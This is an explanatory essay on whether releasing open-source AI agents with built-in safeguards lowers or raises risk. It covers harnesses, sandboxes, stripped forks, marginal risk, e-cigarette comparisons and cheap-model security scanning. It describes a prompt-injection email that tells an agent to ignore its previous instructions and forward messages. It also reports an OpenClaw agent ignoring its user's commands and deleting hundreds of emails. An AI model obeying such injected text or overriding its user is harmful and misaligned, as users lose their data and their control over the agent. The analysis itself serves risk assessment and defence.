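# Open-Source AI with Built-In Safeguards: Does Releasing It Reduce or Increase Risk?

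## Agents, harnesses, safeguards and forks

A programmer must decide whether to publish an AI agent she built to read her email and run commands on her computer. An agent is a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, connected to software that lets it take actions. Hers can search an inbox, send replies, move files and install programs. Similar agents are already free to download, and some do all this without asking permission. Hers asks before it sends or deletes a message, and it runs commands only inside one folder.

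Developers of other AI software, such as models, security tools and programs that imitate voices, face the same decision. Their software is usually dual-use, meaning that it serves both legitimate and harmful ends. An agent that can clear an office worker's backlog can also search a stolen account. The approval prompt and the folder limit are safeguards, measures meant to prevent harmful use or accidents. A working agent published together with its safeguards is a safeguarded implementation. After publication, anyone can make a fork, an independent copy that its holder is free to change. A fork with its safeguards removed is a stripped copy. The possibility of stripped copies makes her decision hard, and how much it should worry her depends on how the agent works and where its safeguards are.

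### The agent loop

Suppose a user tells an agent to clear out old newsletters. The software around the model assembles a prompt containing her request, standing instructions, a list of available tools and a few facts about the computer. It sends the prompt to the model, which replies with either a message for her, which ends the turn, or a request for a tool call, such as a search of the inbox for the word "unsubscribe". The model only produces text naming the tool and its inputs, and the software runs the search. The software then appends the results to the prompt and sends it back, and the model uses them to propose the next step.

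*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, where a single request can set off hundreds of tool calls. Every result is added to the prompt, but a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so Codex replaces the conversation with a shorter version when it passes a set length. This step, called compaction, matters for safety because an instruction left out of the shortened version no longer affects the model.

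A harness is the ordinary code that gives a model its tools, instructions and limits. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* uses "harness" only for the code that runs the agent's loop, and calls the instructions and tool descriptions "scaffolding". Developers normally publish the two together, so "harness" can cover both here. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) lists four components of an agent: the model, the harness, the tools and the environment. The environment is where the agent runs and the files, websites and systems it can reach. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, warns that a well-trained model can still be exploited through a badly configured harness, an overly permissive tool or an exposed environment.

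### Open code and open weights

The programmer would publish a harness. If she releases it as open source, she attaches a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute the code. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) dates the formal definition of open-source software to 1998. The definition has ten criteria, including that the licence must allow derived works and must not discriminate against particular groups or fields of use.

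A language model also has code, but its abilities come from its weights, the numbers (billions in a large model) that training adjusts. Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model. People often call such models open source. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the model developer Z.AI, rejects that label for most of them because their developers withhold the training data and training software. Licences can also fall short of the open-source definition. Meta called its Llama 2 model open source, but Seger and colleagues note that its licence excluded commercial use by companies with more than 700 million monthly users.

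Publishing a model's code without its weights gives most people nothing they can run, since training a leading model cost $10–100 million in computing alone when Seger and colleagues wrote in 2023. But anyone who has the code for the email agent's harness has everything the programmer built, and needs only a model to connect it to.

That model can be closed. Codex CLI, for example, is open source but usually sends its prompts to models on OpenAI's servers. According to Bolin, the user's side then determines the instructions and the list of tools, while OpenAI's server writes the system message, the part of the prompt with the highest priority. The provider of a closed model can also monitor how people use it. Anthropic said that it had banned and reported accounts after it found people using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Open-weight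 AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Someone could therefore rewrite the email agent's entire harness and still run into the safeguards of the company whose model it calls.

The user can, however, change the server's address in the settings. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) explains that Codex can use any model with the same kind of interface, including an open-weight model on the user's own machine. No provider handles the user's requests when the model runs locally.

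### Where a safeguard sits

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) sorts safeguards by stage of the model's lifecycle, from the choice of training data to monitoring after deployment. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) sorts them by how much control the developer needs over the setting in which the model runs. For someone deciding whether to release a model, a safeguard's location is the most useful thing to know about it, because location largely determines who can change it or switch it off afterwards.

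| Location | Example in the email agent | Who controls it after publication |
|---|---|---|
| The model's training | The model refuses to write a fraudulent message | The model's developer if the weights are closed; anyone with a copy if they are open |
| The harness | The agent asks before it sends or deletes mail | Whoever runs the copy |
| The operating environment | The computer confines commands to one folder | Whoever administers the computer |
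| A hosted service | The model's provider screens requests and closes abusive accounts | The provider |
| The output | A hidden mark identifies a message as AI-generated | Whoever runs the software that adds the mark, then anyone who handles the message |
| The licence | A clause forbids use for fraud | The copyright holder, who can go to court |

The programmer doesn't control the safeguards built into the model during training, unless she trains a model herself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence on AI risks, describes the main techniques (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Developers filter hazardous material out of the training data, reward answers that human raters judge helpful and harmless, and train the model on sample attacks so that it learns to resist them. These safeguards come with the model wherever it is used, but they may work less well in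 an agent than in a chatbot. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), agents are often more likely to comply with harmful requests than the same models used as chatbots.

Her own work has been on the harness. Anthropic's products have a comparable mechanism, in which the user marks each kind of action as always allowed, blocked or in need of approval. The agent might, for example, read a calendar freely but ask before sending an invitation. Anthropic concedes that users sometimes tune out repeated prompts, and its coding product also lets them approve a whole plan at once. What looks like an approval rule in a harness can be a sentence in the prompt telling the model to ask first, which works only as long as the model follows it. It can also be code that won't send a message until someone clicks a button, and that works whatever the model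 produces.

The usual safeguard in the operating environment is a sandbox, which limits the files and networks an agent can reach. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that Anthropic prefers fixed limits on files, network and execution to relying solely on permission prompts or safeguards in the model. Such limits make an agent less useful, since one that cannot reach the mail server cannot send mail. A sandbox may also cover less than users assume. The Codex sandbox applies only to the command-line tool that comes with Codex, and tools from other sources have to enforce their own limits. Similarly, the programmer's folder limit would not stop a separate mail tool from emptying the inbox.

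Hosted safeguards include filters on the model's inputs and outputs, and monitoring of accounts for signs of abuse. A filter counts as hosted only while it runs on the provider's machines. If a developer ships the same filter as code with downloadable weights, it becomes part of the harness, which the user controls. Account monitoring has no equivalent for downloadable weights, because the developer cannot see who is using the model or for what.

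Safeguards in the output help other people recognise an action but do not prevent it. For instance, a mail service can check messages for a watermark, a pattern that shows a text or image to be AI-generated. Licence terms work less directly, through the threat of legal action, and Seger and colleagues point out that breaches are hard to track once anyone can download a model. If the programmer adds a clause against fraud, she also restricts a field of use, so her agent is no longer open source under the 1998 definition.

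Control and durability are different, because some safeguards take far more skill and money to remove than others, even for someone who has a complete copy.

### Accidents and misuse

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta, connected OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to her inbox. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports that the agent ignored her commands and deleted hundreds of emails, and that after trying to stop it remotely she had to go to the computer itself. The AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* page is more cautious, saying she reported that the agent attempted to delete emails. Çıtak (2026), in *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent*, says Yue's instruction to wait for confirmation was lost when the software shortened the conversation, a process called compaction. If that is right,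 the safeguard failed because it existed only in the prompt, and a confirmation check in the code would still have applied.

Yue suffered harm by accident, whereas in misuse the user intends the harm. The distinction matters because Yue wanted her safeguards to work, and a thief who runs the email agent on a stolen account does not. Most of what the programmer has built will not stop the thief, because he can approve the agent's actions himself and the folder limit protects his own computer. Only safeguards that work against the user's wishes could stop him, either a refusal trained into the model or a provider that notices the pattern and closes the account. These would have done little for Yue, because deleting old email is an ordinary request with nothing in it to refuse.

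Attacks on the user's own agent fall between accident and misuse. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that the agent will read. Anthropic's example is an email that tells the agent to ignore its previous instructions and forward the last ten messages to a stranger. The attacker is malicious, but the user running the agent is the victim and has every reason to keep the safeguards on. The programmer can therefore treat the case as an accident, since an approval prompt before sending would give the user a chance to catch it.

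Releasing a model openly affects the risk of accidents as well as misuse. Tse and colleagues observe that a flaw in a widely used open-weight model spreads to everything built on it, while a fix reaches only those who choose to install it. They add that further training can weaken a model's safeguards even when the data are harmless and nobody intends it.

### The dispute

To judge the release, the programmer has to compare it with a baseline, which is what people could do if she kept the agent to herself. This baseline includes all the agents without safeguards that people can already download. The marginal risk is the risk that publication adds to the baseline. It could be negative if enough people switched from an unsafeguarded tool to hers, which is called substitution. She could also choose a staged release, widening access in steps with a check before each.

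AI companies disagree about whether open weights help make AI safer. CBS News reports that in a July 2026 letter, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, acknowledged that open-weight models carry "real and distinct risks" but urged policymakers not to prohibit them, arguing in part that open models let people find and repair vulnerabilities. Days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said open weights were at least as likely to make safeguards harder to develop as easier.

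The argument for publishing the email agent is that people who want such an agent can already get one, so withholding hers would not keep the capability from anyone. Publishing it would offer them a version that asks before deleting and limits what its commands can do. Anyone who switched to it from a tool without safeguards would be less exposed to accidents.

The argument against publishing is that anyone can fork the code, remove the safeguards and distribute the result, and a single stripped copy can reach many users. The programmer would then have given those users a more capable agent without the protections that were her reason for releasing it, and she could not take it back.

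## The case for releasing a safeguarded version

Written out in full, the programmer's argument for publishing has four premises:

1. The capability is available anyway.
2. Without a responsible version, people will use versions that have no safeguards.
3. Enough users of the responsible version will leave its safeguards on.
4. The harm this avoids exceeds the harm that new users and stripped copies add.

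She concludes from these four claims that publishing her email agent will reduce harm overall, and her argument depends on all of them. If the first is false, nobody has a comparable agent yet, so there are no accidents for hers to prevent and she is giving a new capability to both office workers and thieves. If the second is false, most people who download it would otherwise have sorted their mail by hand, so any accident they have with it adds to the total. If the third is false, users switch to her agent, turn off the prompts and lose as much email as before. Even if those three are true, a few criminals with a stripped copy could do more damage than the prompts prevent, making the fourth false. Her agent might still reduce harm in some other way, such as by helping defenders trace stolen accounts, but she would have to argue for that separately.

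The first premise concerns marginal risk. The second concerns users' choices, and it is stronger than it seems because it requires both that people run unsafeguarded agents while hers is unavailable and that they give those agents up once she releases hers. The third depends on what people do with safeguards once they have a copy.

### Whether users switch

Nobody appears to have tracked users moving from unsafeguarded AI agents to safeguarded ones. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (2026) calls the academic literature on OpenClaw and similar agents limited. Public health has much better evidence on substitution because it has long practised harm reduction. *Harm Reduction and Moral Desert in the Context of Drug Policy* (2020) defines harm reduction as reducing the harms of a behaviour without trying to make it less common. The standard example is giving clean needles to people who inject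 drugs.

E-cigarettes are a closer match for the email agent. They give smokers a less harmful way to take nicotine, but they also appeal to people who have never smoked. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must weigh both effects before it lets a company sell a new product. The US House of Representatives' *House Report 111-58, Part 1*, on the bill that gave the agency this power, explains that "safe" was the wrong test for an inherently dangerous product. The bill's test was whether regulation was "appropriate for the protection of the public health". The FDA's *Tobacco Products Marketing Orders* says that under this standard the agency considers the risks and benefits to the whole population, including people who do not use tobacco.

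Six US states restricted flavoured e-cigarettes in 2019 and 2020, which made the safer product less attractive and provided a rough test of whether people would switch to cigarettes. *State E-Cigarette Flavor Restrictions and Tobacco Product Use in Youths and Adults* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares those states with the rest. Among people aged 18 to 24, vaping in 2022 was 6.7 percentage points below its expected trend, while smoking was 2.7 to 3.7 points above its own in each year from 2021 to 2023. *Flavored E-Cigarette Sales Restrictions and Young Adult Tobacco Use* (2024) covers ages 18 to 29 and estimates that, outside Maryland, restrictions produced 3.1 to 4.4 extra daily smokers for every five fewer daily vapers.

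These results support premise 2, since some people evidently use the more dangerous product when the safer one gets worse, but they are weaker than they first appear. Between 2019 and 2023, smoking among 18- to 24-year-olds fell from 6.7% to 3.8% in the states with restrictions and from 12.1% to 6.3% in the others. The first fall is half the second in percentage points, but the proportional falls are close, at 43% and 48%. Cheng and colleagues also found no effect on smoking among people aged 25 or older, and their results varied from state to state. Whether people would use the dangerous version instead seems to depend on which people are involved.

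The quality of a substitute also affects switching. *Vaping and smoking trajectories among youth and adults in the United States* (2026) cites a population study in which the rate of quitting cigarettes rose faster among smokers who vaped than among other smokers, but only after 2017. The company JUUL had introduced a new kind of nicotine liquid in 2016, and by 2018 it accounted for most e-cigarette sales. The timing suggests that the new product helped smokers quit, but this is only a correlation. The FDA's account of a later JUUL product, as reported by CStore Decisions, offers a more direct comparison. After six weeks, 28.4–49.3% of smokers using the menthol version had stopped smoking entirely, against 19.9–34.6% of those using the tobacco-flavoured one. The more appealing version did better, although six weeks is a short time and the ranges overlap.

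The appeal of e-cigarettes also attracts people who have never smoked. *Perceptions of FDA-authorized e-cigarettes and use interest among young adults* (2024) reports that vaping among young American adults rose from 13.7% in 2017 to 23.7% in 2022, and that more than half of those who vaped in recent years had never smoked. Some researchers doubt that e-cigarettes help smokers much. *Tobacco advertising, cross-over effects, and US adolescent progression* (2026) says that good US population studies have found no association between e-cigarettes and successful quitting, which is hard to reconcile with the figures after 2017. *From safer alternative to public health crisis* (2026) calls the net effect uncertain when one product helps some smokers and makes other people dependent on nicotine.

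The FDA has looked for ways to help smokers switch to e-cigarettes without attracting new users. When it authorised new products in May 2026, it praised device access restrictions, a technology meant to keep young people from using an e-cigarette while adult smokers get a wider choice of flavours. Fortune (2026) reports that health groups condemned the agency's first approval of fruit-flavoured vapes, and that the agency's own memo acknowledged shortcomings in the manufacturer's data. Whatever draws people away from unsafeguarded AI agents will also attract people who have never run one, and the programmer cannot keep them out because anyone can download open-source code.

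Software security has a less encouraging case. OpenSSL is a library that other programs use to encrypt their connections, and in 2014 a group of developers forked it to fix several of its problems. Their version, LibreSSL, was also free, but Corbet's *LibreSSL languishes on Linux* (2021) described its adoption on Linux systems as slow from the start. Alpine Linux made it the main encryption library for a while but went back to OpenSSL in January 2019, according to an article quoted in Dale's mailing-list thread *LibreSSL* (2021).

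Gentoo, another Linux system, dropped support for LibreSSL in February 2021, and Górny (2021) explains why in *LibreSSL support discontinued*. LibreSSL was presented as compatible with newer OpenSSL functions that it lacked, so Gentoo's developers had to keep patching other programs to work with it. The patching often delayed security fixes, and some faults still got through and broke systems in use. Meanwhile, OpenSSL's development had sped up, and the original reasons for the fork no longer applied. So the safer version had lost its advantage and become a source of risk. If competition from the fork helped improve OpenSSL, people who never switched also benefited, but Górny does not make that claim.

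A safeguarded agent could face the same difficulty. *ASTELD* (2026), a classification of agent software with OpenClaw as its main case, counts more than 40,000 add-ons in OpenClaw's marketplace by April 2026. A user who depends on several of them will hesitate to move to an agent that cannot run them. Price is unlikely to change that decision, because most open-source agents are free to download and the user pays for the model either way. Convenience matters more, and *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) attributes OpenClaw's rapid spread to its convenience and easy setup. In an interview for GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026), OpenClaw's maintainers said that users complained when the project tightened its limits on where the agent could work.

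The closest thing to data on switching between agents is the popularity of OpenClaw's imitators. More than 50 derivative projects appeared within three months of OpenClaw's breakthrough, according to *ASTELD*. One of them, NanoClaw, gives each agent its own isolated container, and VentureBeat presented it as a lighter, more secure version of OpenClaw. By late April 2026, NanoClaw had 28,000 stars on the code-hosting site GitHub, where users can star projects that interest them. ZeroClaw, which advertises protection against memory errors, had 30,600, and Nanobot, which advertises simplicity, had the most of the group with 37,400. OpenClaw itself had more than 360,000 and reached about 388,000 by late August.

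Safer alternatives therefore found an audience, and OpenClaw kept growing. Stars don't measure switching, because one person can star both projects and use neither. They are also a poor guide to business use. *ASTELD* says OpenClaw had no customers among the 500 largest US companies and attributes this to its lack of access controls and audit records. Tencent's ClawPro, a version for Chinese companies, adds similar protections. Companies that adopt ClawPro because OpenClaw was too risky are new users brought in by the safeguards. If their staff had been running OpenClaw unofficially, some would count as switchers, but nobody seems to have published figures on that either.

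### Adding up the harm

*Harm Reduction: A Misnomer* (2020) objects that harm-reduction programmes take a behaviour as given, pick out the harms that a particular measure can reduce, and fail to count the rest. The programmer could make the same mistake by counting only the inboxes her prompts would save. A fuller sum is:

**Change in harm = −S(a − b) + N[(1 − f)b + fa] + Mm − D**

S is the number of people who switch to her agent from one without safeguards. The average user suffers accident harm of a without safeguards and b with them, so each switcher avoids a − b. N is the number of users who would otherwise have run no agent, and f is the share of them who run hers without safeguards, because they either turned them off or downloaded a copy with them removed. M is the number of additional attackers, m is the harm each does, and D is the harm that defenders prevent with the agent. A negative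 total means that publication reduces harm.

These numbers are invented and only show how the sum behaves. One unit of harm is one emptied inbox, and 6,000 people switch to the version with safeguards. An average user suffers 0.01 units a year without safeguards, or one emptied inbox per hundred users, and 0.002 with them. The switchers together avoid 6,000 × 0.008 = 48 units a year. If 5% of new users run the agent without safeguards, an average new user adds 0.95 × 0.002 + 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0024 units a year. The example starts with no added attackers and no benefit to defenders.

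| Invented case | Switchers | New users | Attackers | Change in harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 new users | −48 | +24 | 0 | −24 |
| 20,000 new users | −48 | +48 | 0 | 0 |
| 10,000 new users and five added attackers at 10 units each | −48 | +24 | +50 | +26 |
| 20,000 new users and five added attackers at 10 units each | −48 | +48 | +50 | +50 |

Without attackers or defenders, each switcher avoids 0.008 units of harm and each new user adds 0.0024, so publication reduces harm if there are fewer than about 3.3 new users for every switcher. A count of 100,000 downloads doesn't show that a release made anyone safer, because it doesn't separate switchers from new users.

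The limit of 3.3 depends on how well the safeguards work. If they only halve accidents, so that b is 0.005, a switcher avoids 0.005 units and a new user adds 0.00525, and publication increases harm once there are roughly as many new users as switchers. With the original accident rates, the limit falls to about 1.3 if half the new users run the agent without safeguards. The calculation also assumes that all switchers keep the safeguards on. Those who turn the prompts off avoid no harm and should not be counted in S.

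Developers cannot assume a large gap between a and b just because a product advertises its security. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) describes tests of OpenClaw and five related agents that found significant vulnerabilities in all six. Three of them, QClaw, KimiClaw and MaxClaw, belong to a group that *ASTELD* describes as moving towards stricter security. But the individual changes *ASTELD* lists for these three are mostly integrations with Chinese apps and model providers, so the tests provide little evidence about agents designed around isolation, such as NanoClaw.

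When a new product is much safer than the one it replaces, releasing it can reduce total harm even if it attracts many new users. *Investigating the population health impact of an oral tobacco–derived nicotine pouch product* (2026) uses a model to estimate that selling the pouches in the US would prevent 476,000 premature deaths between 2020 and 2100. The risk of young people taking up nicotine would have to rise by more than 4,800% to cancel the benefit, provided that adult smokers kept switching at the same rate. The model appears to be the manufacturer's own, which is a reason for caution about the exact figure. The threshold is so high because cigarettes kill so many of their users that the benefit of one smoker switching outweighs the harm to a great many new users. An email agent without safeguards is far less dangerous to the average user than cigarettes are, and the programmer has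 no comparable data on how much safer hers is.

Harm from attackers can outweigh all of these benefits. In the invented case, one attacker who does 10 units of harm cancels the benefit from 1,250 switchers, and three added attackers would turn the first row of the table from a reduction into an increase. When a capability lets one person do great damage, M and m determine whether release increases or reduces total harm, and a developer learns little by refining her estimates of accident rates. M counts only people whom publication newly enables, so a thief who already has an equally good agent adds nothing. If the developer's agent is better than the one he has, he may do more harm than before, and Mm has to include the increase. The defenders' term can reduce harm by just as much, particularly for tools that find security flaws before an attacker does.

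The sum leaves out the ordinary benefits of using the agent. In the second row of the table, 20,000 people have gained an assistant that clears their newsletters, but the sum counts them only as 48 units of harm. A release could therefore be well worth making even if its total were zero or slightly positive. But the four premises are supposed to establish that the release makes people safer, and a total of zero or more would mean it did not.

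### Arguments from openness

Developers also defend open release for reasons other than substitution. Seger and colleagues discuss the arguments that openness lets outsiders evaluate a system, speeds up useful progress, and keeps control of AI from concentrating in a few companies. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary, adds privacy, since people can run an open model without sending their data to its developer. Most of these arguments would apply equally to an agent without safeguards.

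Outside scrutiny is a partial exception, because researchers can look for flaws in a bare agent but can check a safeguard only if the developer publishes it too. *ASTELD* reports that OpenClaw's approval prompts have had several flaws in which the command the user approved differed from the one the software ran. An independent reader of the code can find that kind of error.

Seger and colleagues accept that openness has generally helped defenders more than attackers in traditional software. They expect the balance to shift for highly capable models, whose flaws take longer to investigate and are harder to repair. The programmer's harness is ordinary code that she can repair like any other software, so the argument from scrutiny is stronger for her than for someone releasing weights, although she still cannot make people install the repair.

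The argument that open models aid progress is hard to reconcile with safeguards, because the freedom that lets a hospital adapt a model also lets someone else remove them. By August 2025, AI Frontiers counted over 38,000 published derivatives of Mistral's models, 140,000 of Meta's Llama and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen, as evidence that people adapt open models to their own fields. Privacy also limits safeguards, because it rules out account monitoring.

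Evidence for the economic benefits is indirect. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) found few studies of what open-weight models contribute, so they reasoned from related cases, such as an estimate that open-source software will add about 2.2% to national output in the long run. They also cite GitHub's count of nearly 150,000 open generative-AI projects in 2024, almost double the year before, and a surge in contributors from Asia, Africa and Latin America, which GitHub linked only indirectly to open AI tools.

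Safeguards help most with widening access. Someone who cannot tell a harmless command from a destructive one needs limits that an expert might do without, and a company may refuse to install an agent that keeps no record of its actions. But every person who could not use an agent before and now can is both a benefit of wider access and part of N in the harm sum, so a developer who cites wide uptake as an advantage should also count the accidents and misuse that come with it.

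AI Frontiers concedes that open models are easier to misuse and may be impossible to withdraw, but argues that anyone who wants to restrict them should first produce specific evidence of harm. In August 2025, it found little sign that the open models then available had materially raised catastrophic risk. Seger and colleagues argue that developers can often get the benefits of openness in less risky ways, such as giving researchers and auditors controlled access. The programmer could have the email agent tested this way by sending her code to a dozen security researchers and asking them to break it. But controlled access wouldn't help an office worker who can't afford a commercial agent, or a developer who wants to adapt the programmer's agent to another language.

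## When a capability counts as already available

The programmer's first premise is that people can get an agent like hers anyway. To support it, she might cite a laboratory's video, a company's subscription service or a page of free downloads. Each gives different people access to the capability. A thief who can't write code, for example, couldn't build an agent from the video. The claim that a capability "already exists" can have at least five meanings.

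| Meaning | Example for the email agent | Who has the capability |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has demonstrated it | A laboratory shows an agent picking every bank statement out of a mailbox | The laboratory |
| Experts can reproduce it | A good engineer could build the same agent in a month | People with the skill and the time |
| A company sells it as a service | The agent runs on the company's machines for a monthly fee | Customers, until the company closes their accounts |
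| Anyone can download it | The code is on a public site, with forty pages of setup instructions | People who can get it to run |
| A novice can use it | An installer asks for an email password and does the rest | Nearly anyone |

These meanings don't form a ladder. A novice may use a hosted agent for a year before any expert can download one.

Suppose free agents can already search a mailbox, but setting one up takes an experienced programmer two days. The email agent has the same abilities and installs in five minutes. It gives a working tool to thieves who could not have managed the older setup, even though an engineer who already runs an older agent gains nothing from it. If 200 thieves can run the existing agents and 5,000 could run the email agent (both numbers are invented), publication could add as many as 4,800 attackers to the harm sum without adding any ability that a researcher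 would call new.

The result changes if the only comparable agent is hosted by a provider. Office workers already have what they need, so her release does little for them. It helps the thief more, because he can run a copy on his own computer, where the provider can't monitor him. If she published a clever search method as code without an installer, that would help experts but not novices.

So the first premise must specify which group of people the capability is already available to. A foreign intelligence service may need only a demonstration, since its engineers can build a working tool themselves, whereas petty criminals need software that is ready to install.

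### Marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defines the marginal risk of open-weight models as the extent to which they increase the risk of intentional misuse beyond that from closed models or older technologies, such as web search. A model that repeats what Wikipedia already explains about a virus adds little marginal risk, even if its answers look alarming. The definition leaves out accidents, so it would cover the thief but not the deletion of Summer Yue's emails.

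Their framework has six steps, which the programmer could apply to her own agent. First, she names the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. An example is a criminal with a list of stolen passwords who wants bank details from thousands of mailboxes. Second, she describes the risk that exists without her release by finding out what he can do with ordinary search and the agents he can already download. Third, she lists existing defences, such as login alerts and banks' fraud checks. Fourth, she looks for evidence that her agent would add to the risk. Fifth, she considers how easily defenders could adapt, perhaps by having mail providers flag accounts being searched at machine speed. Finally, she states her assumptions and what she is unsure of.

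Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published studies of misuse against these steps and found the analysis incomplete in six. They concluded only that none of the six showed by itself that open models had increased the risk, not that the studies were wrong.

They also carried out two preliminary analyses. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws. Attackers had long had other tools for this, defenders could use the same models, and the researchers knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded with open ones. They judged the marginal risk considerable for sexual images made without the subject's consent. Photoshop had made such images possible for years, but someone could now adapt an open model to a particular person and pass it to people with no editing skill. Many of these models ran on a laptop or phone. In the table's terms, the models gave novices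 a capability that skilled editors already had.

Kapoor and colleagues allow the baseline to be either the world as it is or a more restricted release. An analyst who uses a restricted release must check how well the restrictions work, since people get round the safeguards on hosted models too. Publishing the email agent might add very little risk compared with not releasing it, but might add a good deal compared with offering only a hosted version.

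The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) applied the idea to policy in a 2024 report for the president, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it was greater with open weights than with closed ones, and greater than the risk from other technologies or from models outside the report's scope, such as smaller ones. The risk also had to come from future releases and add to the risk from weights already in circulation. NTIA found too little evidence to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be, and it recommended that the government monitor the risks.

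NTIA used marginal risk to avoid rules that treated open models more strictly than equally risky alternatives. A developer who cites it to defend a release uses it for a different purpose, and NTIA warned that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another. NTIA also noted that researchers mostly study released models, so evidence that would justify holding a model back may arrive only after its release.

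Both works are now more useful for their method than for their findings. In 2024 NTIA called the marginal risk to cybersecurity unclear and thought phishing and similar deception might be the most significant part of it in the near term. Two years later, a researcher reported finding previously unknown flaws in foundational software with several models, including one that anyone could download. Government testers in Britain and the United States also found that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, helped develop attacks without refusing, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. These findings don't prove that criminals are using the models successfully, which is the evidence Kapoor and colleagues looked for. But an analyst could no longer justify their low-risk verdict on the grounds they gave in 2024, and would have to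 go through the six steps again.

### What a better harness adds

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it said was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that only selected organisations could use it. On 9 June it released Fable, a constrained version. Three days later the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable. Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign nationals, so it closed Fable to everyone.

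The security expert Bruce Schneier argued that such a ban could at best delay the problem. In *The Anthropic “Fable” Saga Proves*, he wrote that the harness matters as much as the model and that improving a harness doesn't require a data centre. After Mythos showed what was possible, open-source developers tried to build harnesses that would get similar results from cheaper models, and he judged that they had largely succeeded. He cited an unnamed Prague company that replicated Mythos's few verifiable security feats with a much smaller model and a more sophisticated harness, and an unnamed group that matched Fable by combining cheaper models.

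The Prague company is almost certainly AISLE, which sells AI security tools. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, lists Schneier among the experts who quoted AISLE's report. The report's author, AISLE founder Stanislav Fort, has a commercial interest in showing that the system around a model matters more than the model. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort describes a test with almost no harness. His team took Mythos's best-known find, a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, extracted the function that contained it, explained the function's role and sent it to eight small or cheap models in a single request. All eight spotted the flaw, including one that cost $0.11 per million tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

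Critics objected that the eight models never had to find that function among millions of lines of code, because AISLE had told them where to look. A reader pointed out that one of the models still reported a flaw after FreeBSD had repaired the function. Fort tested six models on the repaired version, three times each. Only one correctly judged it safe every time, and three wrongly reported a flaw every time. Detecting a flaw every time is much weaker evidence of skill when a model also flags safe code. One of the eight models recovered the whole chain of reasoning for a subtler flaw in OpenBSD, another operating system.

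AISLE's follow-up, Fort's *System Over Model*, addresses the main objection. It presents a scanner of about 1,700 lines that sends every file in a codebase to a cheap model, asks it for possible flaws and has it review its own findings. Fort's team ran the scanner on FreeBSD's core, about 35,000 files, and had hundreds of candidates left after the automatic review. The team checked the 30 to 40 most promising and found several real bugs, some of which FreeBSD's maintainers have confirmed. All the team's scans and tests, run over a weekend, cost under $100 in model fees. Cheap models therefore found new flaws without being told where to look, but people and stronger AI tools had to sort the results, and Fort expects the scanner to miss many of the more complex flaws that AISLE has found by other means. He also calls the scanner deliberately simple, which doesn't fit Schneier's description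 of a more sophisticated harness.

Neither test covered everything Mythos did. Anthropic reported that Mythos had also turned the FreeBSD flaw into a working attack, with a payload split across 15 requests. None of the cheap models came up with that method when AISLE described the problem to them. Several proposed other solutions, which nobody ran. AISLE says it does not claim to have matched Mythos at generating attacks autonomously.

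Other evidence better supports Schneier's general point about harnesses. A test on the security blog clearbluejar ran AISLE's scanner with open models on a local machine and found the FreeBSD flaw among 30 false alarms. Adding one checking stage to the harness cut the false alarms to five and kept the real flaw. In August a researcher reported in APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026) that his open-source harness had reproduced Mythos's published findings and discovered new flaws, both with commercial models and with GLM 5.1, which anyone can download. He was reporting on his own software, but his result is much closer to what Schneier described.

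The phrase "several cheaper models" probably refers to a test by OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many models through one service. Thomas reports in *Surpassing Frontier Performance with Fusion* that a panel of three cheaper models scored 64.7% on a set of 100 research tasks, against 65.3% for Fable alone. The tasks were in fields such as law, medicine and finance, and none tested hacking. Opus 4.8, a more expensive Anthropic model, wrote the panel's final answers, and two copies of Opus 4.8 combined the same way scored 65.5%. Much of the gain may therefore come from comparing and rewriting drafts.

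The scores also depend heavily on the setup. In an earlier version of the test, published in May in *Surpassing Frontier Performance with Model Fusion* (Thomas, 2026), one of the panel's members scored 40.6% on its own. In June the same model scored 60.3%. OpenRouter says that its panel is not a drop-in replacement for Fable, which does best on long tasks that the test didn't include.

By the summer of 2026, then, experts could reproduce much of Mythos's flaw-finding, but not its most advanced attacks, with models that anyone could buy or download. Schneier himself writes that Fable's main advance was to need less expertise and less of a harness, so everyone could now do what experienced developers had been able to do since the previous year. If he is right, releasing Fable did add to what novices could do, because they could never have built the harness themselves.

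His argument also weakens a defence the programmer might offer, that the models are already available and she is only publishing ordinary code around them. If a better harness can bring a cheap model close to a restricted one, that ordinary code may be the missing part. Publishing it would improve every compatible model that people have already downloaded.

### How far open models trail

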